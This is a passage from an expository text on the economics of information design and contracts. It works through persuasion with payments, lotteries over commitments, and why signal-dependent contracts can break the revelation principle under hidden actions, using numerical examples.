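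Without discounts, this is the courtroom example with different labels, so the shop sells to 60 percent of customers and makes $90 per customer. With discounts, it does better by recommending the product every time. The customer then expects to lose $40, so the shop offers a $40 discount and makes $110 per customer. Under the weight-2 rule, the shop would tell the truth, because $150 is less than twice the customer's $100 loss. The best scheme is therefore neither of the two candidates.

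The shop behaves as if the weight were 1. An extra unsuitable sale still makes the advice "buy" $100 less attractive. It also makes the advice "don't buy" less valuable, but that costs the shop nothing because it cannot charge for that advice anyway. Geffner gives a formula that covers every two-action case with non-negative payments. If the agent would expect *R*₀ from always taking one action and *R*₁ from always taking the other, the smallest total payment that makes her obey is

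max(0, *R*₀ − *R*) + max(0, *R*₁ − *R*).

The effective weight on her payoff is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two terms are positive. For the shop, always recommending the product gives *R* = −$40. Never buying gives $0 and always buying gives −$40, so the formula gives $40 + $0.

Luo approaches the same one-shot problem through beliefs. At any posterior, the smallest payment that induces an action leaves the agent indifferent between that action and what she would have done unpaid. She is therefore no better off than she would be with the same information and no payment, so she can gain from the principal's ability to pay only if that ability changes what the principal tells her.

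This also simplifies the search for the best scheme. Within a region of beliefs where the agent would choose the same action without payment, the payment needed to induce any given action is linear in beliefs. The value function there is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and spreading beliefs out to the edges of the region never lowers the principal's profit. Luo therefore computes the profit only at the corners of these regions, which are finite in number, and interpolates between them.

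For the shop, the corners are the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 that the product suits the customer. At 0 the shop sells with a $100 discount and makes $50, and at 1/2 it sells without a discount and makes $150. The prior of 0.3 is a mixture of 0 and 1/2 with weights 0.4 and 0.6, so the shop makes 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $150 = $110 on average. Both signals in this scheme lead to a purchase, and merging them gives a single "buy" signal with the average discount of $40, which is the direct scheme above.

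The shop tells the customer nothing if it can offer discounts, but without them it has to give him some information to sell at all. Li (2017), in *A model of Bayesian persuasion with transfers*, had already found this effect in a model where the principal first produces information and then offers money. In that model, a limit on payments may lead the principal to produce more information.

When the principal and agent interact repeatedly, the principal can also reward the agent with future information. Luo proves that there is always an optimal contract in which the principal pays nothing until it has committed to reveal the state in every later period. More information lets the agent choose better, and where her new choice would hurt the principal, the principal can pay her to keep her old one. Rewarding her this way later costs the principal no more than paying her the same benefit now.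 In Luo's ride-hailing example, the platform withholds information about trips until a randomly timed promotion, after which it reveals everything and pays the driver.

### Promising payments instead of promising to disclose

All of these schemes require the principal to commit to a rule for what it will say. Geffner lets the principal commit only to payments. Before the state is drawn, the principal promises sums that depend on the agent's action and on the state, which somebody verifies afterwards. It can promise to pay the agent or to burn (destroy) the money. After making these promises, it can say whatever it likes.

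A promise to burn money can make advice believable. If the shop must burn $200 whenever it sells someone an unsuitable product, it no longer wants to make that sale and will advise against it. The customer follows the advice, so the shop never burns anything. But this promise makes the shop entirely honest, so it sells only to the 30 percent of customers whom the product suits and earns an average of $45 per customer. To earn $90, it would have to recommend the product in 3/7 of the unsuitable cases, and no fixed promise to burn money would make it do so.

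Geffner's solution is a lottery over promises. The shop publicly commits to a draw in which the burning promise applies with probability 4/7 and lapses otherwise. The shop alone sees the result, then gives its advice. When the product is unsuitable, it advises against buying if the promise applies and recommends buying if it has lapsed. The customer, who knows only the odds, is in the same position as under the optimal signalling scheme, so the shop makes $90. The result must stay secret because, if the customer saw it, each outcome would be a fixed promise, and the shop's average profit could not exceed what the best fixed promise earns.

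Geffner proves that this works for any finite number of actions. Lotteries over burning promises give the principal exactly its optimal payoff from ordinary persuasion. If the principal can also promise money to the agent, the lotteries give it exactly the optimal payoff in Dughmi and colleagues' model with non-negative payments. The proof that the principal can't do better uses the merging step, which adds up the agent's constraints over all messages that lead to the same action and replaces the payments with their average.

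The lottery also makes the problem easier to compute. Finding the best fixed promise is NP-hard even with two actions, so nobody expects a fast general method. Geffner shows this with the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item is a state in which the two parties disagree. Its weight is what the principal loses by giving way to the agent in that state, and its value is what the agent gains. She obeys only if her total gain is large enough. A fixed promise makes the principal give way in a state either always or never, so it has to pick a subset of states. With a lottery, the principal can give way part of the time. It can then rank the states by the agent's gain per unit of its own loss and work down the list until she gains enough, giving way part of the time in at most one state.

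For two actions, the best lottery therefore needs only two promises that differ in a single state. With more actions, the principal solves the linear program with payments and converts the solution into a lottery, which takes polynomial time in total. For *n* states and *m* actions, the lottery needs at most *n*(*m* − 1) + 1 promises, or 901 for a hundred states and ten actions.

With two actions, a principal that makes a fixed promise loses at most its stake in one state, which is the difference the action makes to its payoff there multiplied by the probability of that state. This loss is small if there are many states and none is very likely. These values assume that the parties reach the best equilibrium for the principal. That assumption matters more here because the agent can always ignore advice that the principal hasn't committed to. Even in the worst equilibrium, a principal that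 chooses its promise well can secure the highest total payoff from always taking the same action, minus what the agent could expect without advice or payment. For the shop, that is $110, the same as with the best discount scheme.

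## Which contracts for hidden actions keep recommendations sufficient?

If the company cannot watch the freelancer work, it can pay her only for results, and the difficulty of the job affects how often her effort produces them. Castiglioni and Chen proved that one recommendation per action is still enough when the principal uses either a single contract or a state-dependent contract. They found a counterexample for signal-dependent contracts, which lie between these two in flexibility.

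### The model

In their model, each state has its own matrix of outcome probabilities, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. On an easy job, for example, the freelancer's row for working is 0.9 (repaired) and 0.1 (broken). *F*(*j* | *a*, ω) is the probability of outcome *j* when the agent takes action *a* in state ω.

The cost *c*(*a*) of each action and the principal's reward *r*(*j*) from each outcome are the same in every state, and both parties know them. One action has zero cost to the agent, like coasting in the freelancer example.

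The principal chooses the signal probabilities π(*s* | ω) and the payments *z*(*s*, ω, *j*) together. With ten actions, a hundred states and five outcomes, a direct scheme specifies 5,000 payments if the contract is state-dependent, 50 if it is signal-dependent and 5 if there is a single contract.

Let *R*(*a*, ω) be the principal's expected reward from action *a* in state ω, and let *Z*(*s*, *a*, ω) be the expected payment:

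*Z*(*s*, *a*, ω) = the sum over outcomes *j* of *F*(*j* | *a*, ω) × *z*(*s*, ω, *j*).

If *a*(*s*) is the action that the agent takes after signal *s*, the principal wants to maximise the sum over all states and signals of

*p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*R*(*a*(*s*), ω) − *Z*(*s*, *a*(*s*), ω)].

The obedience constraint for a signal *s* that leads to action *a* is

Σ *p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*Z*(*s*, *a*, ω) − *c*(*a*)] ≥ Σ *p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*Z*(*s*, *b*, ω) − *c*(*b*)] for every *b*.

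When the principal could see the action, the payment appeared on only one side of this constraint, because the agent lost it by disobeying. When the action is hidden, the payment appears on both sides, because an agent who disobeys may still be paid. For example, a freelancer who coasts on an easy job still collects the bonus 30 percent of the time. The expected payment also differs from state to state, so it can no longer be moved outside the sum.

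Both formulas multiply the signal probability π(*s* | ω) by the payment *z*(*s*, ω, *j*), and the principal chooses both factors. Castiglioni and Chen point out that fixing either one leaves a linear program. Their two positive results handle this product in different ways.

### A single contract

With a single contract, the payments are the same after every signal, so they can be held fixed while the signals change. Once they are fixed, the agent's expected payoff from an action in a given state is just a number, and so is the principal's:

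*u*(*a*, ω) = *Z*(*a*, ω) − *c*(*a*) and *v*(*a*, ω) = *R*(*a*, ω) − *Z*(*a*, ω).

When a scheme uses a single contract, the problem is ordinary persuasion and the merging proof applies unchanged. The principal can keep the contract, merge all the signals that lead to the same action, and earn what it earned before.

Suppose the company pays $600 for a successful repair whatever it says about the job. Working instead of coasting then gains the freelancer 0.6 × $600 − $300 = $60 on an easy job and costs her $300 − 0.3 × $600 = $120 on a hard one. This has the same structure as the courtroom example, with different stakes. She will follow the advice "work carefully" as long as a job that gets this advice is at least twice as likely to be easy as hard. Easy jobs have probability 0.4, so the company can also give this advice on hard jobs with total probability 0.2, a third of all hard jobs. These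 are the jobs it described as "routine" in the original example. It recommends coasting on the remaining hard jobs, and its average profit is $672.

A higher bonus makes working more attractive, so the company can recommend working on more of the hard jobs. With a bonus of about $714, the freelancer works on every job and the company earns about $771. This is the most the company can earn with a single contract, and it needs only one signal to do so.

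The argument does not depend on the form of the contract. Castiglioni and Chen apply it to linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward.

They also prove that a best scheme always exists under a single contract. Payments have no upper limit, so a best scheme could fail to exist if the principal kept gaining by raising them. This can't happen, because an agent can always ignore the signals. If the company promised more than about $3,833 for a repair, a freelancer who always worked would expect to gain more than 0.6 × $3,833 − $300 ≈ $2,000, which is all that a repair is worth. Obeying the signals must give her at least as much, so the company would lose money. A best scheme could also fail to exist because the principal's profit jumps when a small change in payments makes the agent switch actions. But she breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the principal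 can reach the higher profit at the point where she switches.

### A state-dependent contract

Now suppose the company offers a $600 bonus for jobs it calls "routine" and a $1,000 bonus for jobs it calls "demanding", and the freelancer works in both cases. The company could merge the two signals by writing only "take the job" and sealing the contract it would have offered in an envelope, to be opened when the work is over. The freelancer would have worked whichever contract she saw, so she works without seeing it.

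Because she cares only about expected money, the company can replace the sealed contract with one that pays the average bonus for the job's difficulty. The envelope for an easy job always contains the $600 contract, so the average is $600. The envelope for a hard job contains the $600 contract one time in three and the $1,000 contract otherwise, so the average is about $867. The result is a state-dependent contract with a single recommendation.

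Castiglioni and Chen's proof does this for any number of states, actions and outcomes. Suppose the agent takes action *a* after signal *s* and also after signal *t*. The principal replaces them with a signal *m*, which it sends with probability π(*m* | ω) = π(*s* | ω) + π(*t* | ω), and sets

*z*(*m*, ω, *j*) = [π(*s* | ω) *z*(*s*, ω, *j*) + π(*t* | ω) *z*(*t*, ω, *j*)] ÷ π(*m* | ω).

The weight on each old payment is the share of its signal in that state. If the principal sends neither signal in some state, it never sends *m* there either, and the payment does not matter. Multiplying both sides by π(*m* | ω) gives

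π(*m* | ω) *z*(*m*, ω, *j*) = π(*s* | ω) *z*(*s*, ω, *j*) + π(*t* | ω) *z*(*t*, ω, *j*).

Payments enter the objective and the constraints only through this product, so the rest is bookkeeping. Take any action *b*, including *a* itself. Multiplying the last line by *F*(*j* | *b*, ω) and adding over the outcomes gives

π(*m* | ω) *Z*(*m*, *b*, ω) = π(*s* | ω) *Z*(*s*, *b*, ω) + π(*t* | ω) *Z*(*t*, *b*, ω).

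The cost splits in the same way, because π(*m* | ω) is the sum of the two old probabilities:

π(*m* | ω) [*Z*(*m*, *b*, ω) − *c*(*b*)] = π(*s* | ω) [*Z*(*s*, *b*, ω) − *c*(*b*)] + π(*t* | ω) [*Z*(*t*, *b*, ω) − *c*(*b*)].

Multiplying by *p*(ω) and adding over the states turns the left side into one side of the obedience constraint for *m*, and the right side into the sum of the corresponding sides for *s* and *t*. Action *a* did at least as well as *b* after *s* and after *t*, so it does at least as well after *m*, and the agent obeys.

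The principal's payoff follows in the same way, with its reward in place of the agent's cost:

π(*m* | ω) [*R*(*a*, ω) − *Z*(*m*, *a*, ω)] = π(*s* | ω) [*R*(*a*, ω) − *Z*(*s*, *a*, ω)] + π(*t* | ω) [*R*(*a*, ω) − *Z*(*t*, *a*, ω)].

Its profit is therefore the same in every state. Averaging also preserves limited liability, as it did when the company could see the action.

For the company, the merger looks like this:

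| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of "routine", with a $600 bonus | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance of "demanding", with a $1,000 bonus | 0 | 2/3 |
| Bonus after "take the job" | $600 | $867 |

Before the merger, the freelancer succeeds on a "routine" job with overall probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.44, and on a "demanding" one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The company pays 0.44 × $600 + 0.16 × $1,000 = $424 on average. After the merger it pays 0.36 × $600 + 0.24 × $867, which is also $424. Working raises the freelancer's expected pay by 0.4 × 0.6 × $600 + 0.6 × 0.3 × $867 = $300, which equals her cost. The company earns $1,200 − $424 = $776 both before and after the merger.

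The principal must be allowed to offer the merged contract. A cap on payments doesn't rule it out, because an average of two payments below the cap is also below it. A rule that bonuses must be multiples of $100 would forbid the $867 bonus.

Merging can also let the company do better, since it now has one obedience constraint to satisfy instead of two. On an easy job, effort raises the freelancer's probability of collecting the bonus from 0.3 to 0.9, so each dollar of incentive costs the company 0.9/0.6 = $1.50. On a hard job, effort raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and a dollar of incentive costs only 0.4/0.3 = $1.33. The company should therefore promise nothing on easy jobs and about $1,667 on hard ones. The freelancer still expects to gain 0.6 × 0.3 × $1,667 = $300 from working, but the average payment falls to $400 and the profit rises to $800. No state-dependent contract does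 better here, and with full revelation the company would earn $780.

Castiglioni and Chen show that every scheme has a direct scheme that matches it. A best scheme may still not exist, because in some examples the principal can always do slightly better.

### Why the weights differ between states

Suppose the company averaged the two bonuses with the same weights for every job. "Routine" comes up 60 percent of the time, so the bonus would be 0.6 × $600 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $760. The freelancer would still work, since she would expect to gain 0.42 × $760, or about $319. But the company would now pay 0.6 × $760 = $456 on average instead of $424. The average payment rises because easy jobs, where she succeeds most often, all carried the $600 bonus before the merger and would now carry $760.

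Weighting fees by the overall chance of each signal worked when the company could see the freelancer's action, because she was certain to collect her fee on every job she accepted, so only the average fee mattered. Here her chance of collecting the bonus depends on the difficulty of the job, so it matters which jobs carry which bonus.

The product of signal probability and payment has to come out right in every state separately. With one set of weights for all states, that happens in two situations:

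- The two signals carry the same payments, so the average is the same whatever the weights. This is always true under a single contract.
- The principal sends the two signals in the same proportions in every state, so the difference between them tells the agent nothing about the state.

Otherwise the merged payments must vary with the state, which a signal-dependent contract does not allow. It can set only one bonus after "take the job", so it cannot pay $600 on easy jobs and $867 on hard ones.

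### What a state-dependent contract needs in practice

The company's best contract pays nothing for an easy repair and $1,667 for a hard one. After a successful repair, the company would gain by claiming the job was easy, so someone, such as an outside engineer, has to verify the difficulty. The sealed envelope avoids this, because a court only has to open it and read the contract. But the worker then has to trust the company to have sealed the right contract, when it is always tempted to seal the cheaper one. The model already assumes this sort of trust, because the company commits to its signalling rule.

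In *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, no state determines which of the posted schedules applies, so for credibility the paper requires the principal to be indifferent between all of them, given the action the agent takes. In the company's contract, the difficulty of the job determines the payment, so the company doesn't have to be indifferent.

The freelancer must also agree to work without knowing her bonus. Under the company's best contract, she gets nothing for her effort on 40 percent of jobs, without knowing which ones. If she could work out the difficulty after opening the files but before deciding how hard to work, she would put in little effort on the easy jobs. She must also not mind the gamble. Sealing the envelope works even if she dislikes risk, since she would have worked after seeing either contract, but replacing its contents with an average works only if she cares just about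 expected money.

For these reasons, many models rule such contracts out. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who hires a team and makes payments depend only on the signal, so the state need not be contractible. This restriction affects how much the principal should reveal. They report Jehiel's (2015) result that full revelation is almost never optimal if the principal can contract on the state and there are enough possible states. If the principal can contract only on signals, Kwak (2022) found that the optimal disclosure depends on how much effort raises the chance of success in each state.

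### Myerson's coordination mechanisms

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, extends the honest-reporting principle to agents who also take actions that the principal cannot control, and who act without knowing everything the principal has decided. The principal may ask them questions, send them instructions over many rounds and commit to a decision of its own. In the direct version, as described by Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) in *Interacting mechanisms*, each agent secretly reports what he knows, and the principal then privately recommends an action to him and commits to its own decision. Myerson proved that the principal loses nothing by using only direct mechanisms in which every agent is willing to report honestly and follow his recommendation.

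In Forges and colleagues' statement of the obedience condition, an agent deciding whether to disobey can use his own information and the recommendation, but not the principal's decision, which he need not have seen. If that decision is a payment schedule, he can receive the recommendation while the schedule is still secret, as he does with the envelope.

Suppose everyone knows that a job is hard, so the freelancer needs a $1,000 bonus to work. The company could toss a coin to choose between $800 and $1,200, keep the result secret and recommend working. She would work, because the bonus averages $1,000. If she saw the result first, she would not work whenever it was $800. Secrecy doesn't help the company in this case, since a flat $1,000 bonus costs the same on average. It helps when the difficulty is uncertain, because a secret bonus can then vary with the difficulty without revealing it.

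Myerson's model has finitely many possible decisions for the principal. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) allows any convex set of decisions. Here the agent sees the decision before acting, and his payoff is linear in it. The paper proves that the principal needs at most one decision for each combination of the agent's private information and the action the principal wants from him, or one per action if he has no private information. If two decisions lead to the same action, their average does too, and the principal can use the average instead.

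Generalized principal-agent problems include both contract design and persuasion. The decision is a payment schedule in contract design and the agent's posterior in persuasion, where the posteriors must average to the prior. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) therefore treats contract design as an unconstrained problem and persuasion as a constrained one.

### Why the pattern is not monotone

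Convexity explains why the result holds for the least flexible contracts, fails for more flexible ones and holds again for the most flexible. When the principal chooses signals and payments together, each signal comes with a posterior and a payment schedule. The agent's payoff depends on their product, so it is not linear in the pair. It becomes linear if each signal is described instead by the posterior probability of each state and, for each state and outcome, that probability times the payment.

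The list for "routine" has posterior probabilities of 2/3 (easy) and 1/3 (hard), which multiplied by the $600 bonus give products of $400 and $200. The list for "demanding" has probabilities of 0 and 1 and products of $0 and $1,000. Merging the two signals averages the lists with weights 0.6 and 0.4, giving probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and products of $240 and $520. Dividing each product by its probability gives bonuses of $600 (easy) and $867 (hard).

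The question is whether the averaged list is still one that the contract allows.

- **State-dependent contract:** any non-negative products are allowed, as long as a state with probability zero has a product of zero. An average of two such lists is always another one.
- **Single contract:** the ratio of product to probability is the same in every state and after every signal. Averaging two lists with the same ratio leaves it unchanged.
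- **Signal-dependent contract:** the ratio must be the same in every state but can differ between signals. The average of a list with a ratio of $600 and a list with a ratio of $1,000 generally has different ratios in different states, so it isn't allowed.

A single contract keeps all the lists within one convex set, and a state-dependent contract allows a larger convex set that contains all of them. A signal-dependent contract allows many small convex sets, one for each payment schedule, so the principal can use signals from different sets. The principal can't always merge those signals, because the union of the sets is not convex.

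Even when averaging the contracts for two signals fails, the principal may be able to merge the signals without loss, because some other contract, such as a flat bonus, might do as well with one recommendation. Castiglioni and Chen therefore needed a counterexample to show that sometimes no single recommendation does as well, whatever the contract.

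## Why does a contract that depends only on the signal break the result?

If each signal carries its own bonus, merging two signals can reduce the principal's profit even though the agent does the same work. Castiglioni and Chen prove this using an example with two actions, two outcomes and three states, and calculate the principal's profits. The breakdown of those profits into rents below is not in their paper, but it follows from their numbers and explains the loss.

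### The example

The agent can make an effort, which costs her 5, or make none. A success is worth 10 to the principal and a failure is worth nothing. The number *d* lies between 0 and 1/2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 − 2*d* | *d* | *d* |
| Chance of success without effort | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success with effort | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gain from effort | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

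In state 1, the job succeeds whatever the agent does. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020), which also considers a task of unknown difficulty, calls such a task trivial, because the agent can collect a payment for success without working.

If the principal reveals the state, it can choose the best contract for each one.

- **State 1:** it pays nothing, the agent makes no effort, and it earns 10.
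- **State 2:** effort adds 0.7 to the chance of success, so the bonus has to be 5/0.7 = 50/7, or about 7.14. The principal earns 0.8 × (10 − 50/7) = 16/7, or about 2.29.
- **State 3:** the bonus has to be 5/0.8 = 6.25. The agent always succeeds, so the principal earns 3.75.

Weighted by the priors, this comes to 10(1 − 2*d*) + (16/7 + 15/4)*d* = 10(1 − 2*d*) + (169/28)*d*.

Full revelation uses two signals that lead to effort, one for state 2 and one for state 3, but a direct scheme can have only one such signal.

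### Trying to merge the two signals

Suppose the principal replaces the two signals with a single signal, "make an effort", sent in both states. The agent now thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely. If the bonus is *b*, effort raises her expected pay by 0.7*b* in state 2 and by 0.8*b* in state 3. Under full revelation, effort raised her expected pay by exactly 5 in each state. No single value of *b*, including any average of the two old bonuses, can do that in both states.

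The agent only needs a gain of 5 on average, so some bonuses still get her to work. They differ in what they cost.

| Bonus | Average gain from effort | Effort? | Principal's profit from states 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25, the old bonus for state 3 | 4.69 | no | 1.13*d* |
| 7.14, the old bonus for state 2 | 5.36 | yes | 5.14*d* |
| 6.70, the plain average of the two | 5.02 | yes | 5.95*d* |
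| 6.67, the smallest that works | 5 | yes | 6*d* |
| *Two signals, each with its own bonus* | *5* | *yes* | *6.04d* |

The smallest bonus that works is 5/0.75 = 20/3. This is lower than the plain average of the old bonuses, but the principal still loses *d*/28 compared with full revelation. Letting the agent choose between the two old contracts would not help, because she would always take the higher bonus.

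The merger lowers the bonus in state 2 by about 0.48 and raises it in state 3 by about 0.42. In state 2 the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the principal saves about 0.38 there. In state 3 the agent always succeeds, so the principal pays the full 0.42 more. The extra payment exceeds the saving by 1/28, or about 0.036.

This loss arises because incentives cost more in state 3 than in state 2. As with the freelancer, each unit of incentive costs the principal the chance of success with effort divided by the increase in that chance from effort. This is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, in state 2 and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in state 3. Full revelation provides 5 units of incentive in each state, while a uniform bonus of 20/3 provides about 4.67 in state 2 and 5.33 in state 3. The merger therefore moves a third of a unit from state 2 to state 3, which costs the principal an extra 1/3 × (1.25 − 0.8/0.7)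 = 1/28.

### No direct scheme earns more than 6*d*

The principal could try other direct schemes, for instance by mixing state 1 into one of the signals or recommending effort in only some cases of state 2. Castiglioni and Chen compare such mixtures with full revelation.

If the agent exerts no effort after a signal, the principal pays nothing and earns 10 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. By revealing the state, the principal would earn 10, 2.29 and 3.75 respectively, so it does worse whenever it sends such a signal in state 2 or 3.

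The principal loses by including state 1 in a signal that leads to effort. In state 1 the job succeeds whether or not the agent works, so the principal gets its 10 whichever signal it sends. Including state 1 makes the agent think her effort matters less, so she needs a higher bonus, which the principal then pays in state 1 as well. With *d* = 1/4 and one signal for all three states, effort would raise the chance of success by only 0.375 on average, so the bonus would have to be 13.3, more than the 10 a success is worth.

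These comparisons are enough to show that full revelation beats every direct scheme. Finding the best direct scheme takes one more step. State 1 belongs with "no effort". Let *m* be the probability that the state is 2 and the principal recommends effort, and let *n* be the same probability for state 3. Neither can exceed *d*. The bonus after "make an effort" is then 5(*m* + *n*)/(0.7*m* + 0.8*n*), and after some algebra the total profit is 10(1 − 2*d*) plus

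3*d* − 3*m* − 2*n* + 30(*m* + *n*)²/(7*m* + 8*n*).

The last term is convex because it is a square divided by a positive linear expression. The other terms are linear, so the sum is convex. A convex function on a square region reaches its maximum at a corner, so the principal should recommend effort either always or never in each state.

| Principal recommends effort in | Profit beyond 10(1 − 2*d*) |
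|---|---|
| neither state | 3*d* |
| state 2 only | 4.29*d* |
| state 3 only | 4.75*d* |
| both states | 6*d* |

The best direct scheme therefore earns 10(1 − 2*d*) + 6*d*. When *d* = 1/4, it earns 6.5, compared with about 6.509 under full revelation. The gap is only about 0.14 percent, but any gap refutes the principle. The gap doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties, because it would remain if every bonus were raised slightly.

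### The loss is a higher rent

The merger does not change the agent's action or how often she succeeds. In states 2 and 3 together, the expected reward is 8*d* + 10*d* = 18*d* and the cost of effort is 10*d*, which leaves a surplus of 8*d* for the two parties to divide. The principal earns less after the merger only because the agent gets more.

Let *c* be the cost of effort, *f* the chance of success without effort, and *D* the amount that effort adds. The bonus is *c*/*D* and the agent collects it with probability *f* + *D*, so she expects

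(*f* + *D*) × *c*/*D* = *c* + *cf*/*D*.

The first term covers her cost, and the second is her rent. The rent equals her expected pay if she made no effort, because she would still succeed with probability *f*. Without the rent she would prefer not to work, so the principal has to pay it.

| Signal | *f* | *D* | Rent per job | Probability | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "State 2" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.71 | *d* | 0.71*d* |
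| "State 3" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | *d* | 1.25*d* |
| "Make an effort" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 | 2*d* | 2*d* |

The two separate rents total (55/28)*d*, or about 1.964*d*, and the merged rent is 2*d*. The surplus is 8*d*, so the profit is (169/28)*d* with separate rents and 6*d* with the merged rent.

### When does splitting help?

The same accounting gives a general rule for two actions and two outcomes. Suppose that signals *s* and *t* both lead to effort and that *s* makes up a share λ of their combined probability. Write *k* for the ratio *f*/*D*, so that the rent is *ck*. With separate signals, the average rent per job is

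*c* × [λ*k*(*s*) + (1 − λ)*k*(*t*)].

Merging averages *f* and *D* separately. Since *f* = *kD*, the merged rent is

*c* × [λ*D*(*s*)*k*(*s*) + (1 − λ)*D*(*t*)*k*(*t*)] ÷ *D*(*m*),

where *D*(*m*) = λ*D*(*s*) + (1 − λ)*D*(*t*) is the average gain from effort. This is also an average of the two values of *k*, but it gives more weight to the signal with the larger *D*. Subtracting one rent from the other shows that merging raises the rent per job by

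*c* × λ(1 − λ) × [*D*(*s*) − *D*(*t*)] × [*k*(*s*) − *k*(*t*)] ÷ *D*(*m*).

The sign depends on the two differences in the middle. If the signal with the larger *D* also has the larger *k*, merging raises the rent and the principal does better with separate signals. In the example, both rise between states 2 and 3, *D* from 0.7 to 0.8 and *k* from 1/7 to 1/4. The formula gives 1/56 per job, or *d*/28 over the 2*d* jobs.

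If *D* and *k* move in opposite directions, merging lowers the rent. Suppose we swap the chances of success without effort in the example, making them 0.2 in state 2 and 0.1 in state 3, and leave *D* unchanged. The separate rents are now about 1.43*d* and 0.63*d*, for a total of about 2.05*d*. The merged rent is still 2*d*, because the averages of *f* and *D* have not changed. The principal now prefers to hide which of the two states has occurred.

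The principal loses nothing by merging two signals into a single recommendation if *D* is the same for both or if *k* is. This holds in particular if the agent can never succeed without effort, since *k* is then zero for both signals and she gets no rent under either. Writing a report is such a task, because someone who does nothing has nothing to hand in.

### Two states are already enough

The company and the freelancer fit the same pattern. *k* is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 on an easy job and 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 on a hard job. Both *D* and *k* are higher on easy jobs, so merging costs the company money.

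If the company reveals the difficulty, her rent is $150 on easy jobs and $100 on hard ones, or $120 on average. If it says only "take the job", her rent is $300 × 0.18/0.42, or about $129. The surplus is $900 either way, so the company earns $780 with two signals and about $771 with one, as found earlier. Recommending that she coast on some jobs doesn't help. The company's profit is again convex in the probabilities with which it recommends working, so the best direct scheme recommends work either always or never at each difficulty level. The best such scheme, other than recommending work on every job, earns only $660.

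Two states are enough to show that merging two signals for the same action can hurt. But full revelation in that example uses only two signals, no more than the number of actions. In Castiglioni and Chen's example, state 1 needs a signal that leads to no effort, and states 2 and 3 each need a separate signal that leads to effort, so the best scheme uses three signals for two actions. This is a stronger conclusion because no scheme with only two signals is optimal, even if the principal may use both for the same action.

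### The value function bends

In ordinary persuasion, merging signals that lead to the same action does not lower the sender's payoff, because the value function is linear wherever the agent's action stays the same. With a hidden action and limited liability, the value function is curved there, so merging can lower the payoff.

Suppose the agent has ruled out state 1 and thinks that state 3 has probability *x* and state 2 has probability 1 − *x*. Effort then gives an expected reward of 8 + 2*x* and adds 0.7 + 0.1*x* to the chance of success. Without effort she succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.1*x*. The rent is therefore

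5 × (1 + *x*)/(7 + *x*) = 5 − 30/(7 + *x*).

The principal's profit is the reward minus the cost of 5 and minus this rent:

2*x* − 2 + 30/(7 + *x*).

This is the value function for beliefs of this kind, because the principal always wants effort in states 2 and 3. The term 30/(7 + *x*) makes the function strictly convex. Its value is 2.286 at *x* = 0, 3 at *x* = 1/2, and 3.75 at *x* = 1. The straight line between the two endpoints has the value 3.018 at *x* = 1/2. By revealing the state, the principal earns the value on the line instead of the value on the curve.

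The curve arises because the bonus for a hidden action is the cost divided by *D*, and *D* depends on the belief. Dividing the cost by an average *D* is not the same as averaging the bonuses. When the principal could see the action, the payment it needed was a weighted sum of beliefs, so two such payments could be averaged without loss.

If the agent thinks that state 1 is possible, the profit from inducing effort can be concave rather than convex in her belief. Direct schemes still fall short in this case, because the principal does better by separating out state 1 and paying nothing there.

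### Revealing the state for other reasons

Curello and colleagues also find conditions under which full revelation is optimal when the contract cannot depend on the state, but for a different reason. In their main model, the agent is risk-averse and can choose any level of effort. They assume that effort becomes more productive as the state rises, but at a diminishing rate. They prove that full revelation is optimal if the principal's profit from the best contract when the state is known is convex in the state.

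The proof starts with a signal that leaves several states possible. If the agent learned instead that the state was exactly the average of these, she would work harder for the same payments, and the principal would earn more. Because profit is convex in the state, the profit at the average state is no higher than the average of the profits, so the principal earns at least as much by revealing the state.

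In that model the principal gains by adjusting the agent's effort to the state. If the best effort differs in every state, full revelation is itself a direct scheme, because each signal recommends a different action. The model therefore gives a reason to reveal the state but isn't a counterexample to direct schemes. In Castiglioni and Chen's example, the effort is the same in states 2 and 3, and the principal's only reason to reveal which one has occurred is to lower the rent. Curello and colleagues note that hiding the state may still be better in their model if the best effort hardly varies.

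A theorem in Jehiel's *On Transparency in Organizations* (2015) seems to conflict with this. It shows that if a fully informed agent would take the same action in several states, the principal can generically do better than full transparency, meaning that any exceptions depend on special coincidences in the numbers. In Castiglioni and Chen's example, the informed agent makes an effort in both state 2 and state 3, yet full revelation is the best signal-dependent scheme. It remains the best after any sufficiently small change to the numbers, so the result doesn't depend on such a coincidence.

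The difference more likely comes from the type of action than from whether the contract can depend on the state. Dütting, Li and colleagues describe Jehiel's theorem as one about contracts that can depend on the state, but Curello and colleagues cite it for contracts that cannot. Jehiel compares the dimension of the principal's information with the dimension of the agent's action, which suggests an action that can vary continuously, such as hours worked. With such an action, pooling states shifts the agent's choice by a small amount, and the principal can look for pools that shift it in a useful direction. An agent who either works or doesn't cannot make small adjustments.

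### Without limited liability, direct schemes are enough

As with the freelancer, the agent gets rent only because the principal cannot charge her. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* traces this version of the problem, with two risk-neutral parties and no charges, to Sappington (1983). *Providing Certainty* (2026) points out that when charges are allowed, the agent gets no rent in the standard models, because the principal can lower the agent's pay by the same amount after every outcome without changing her incentives.

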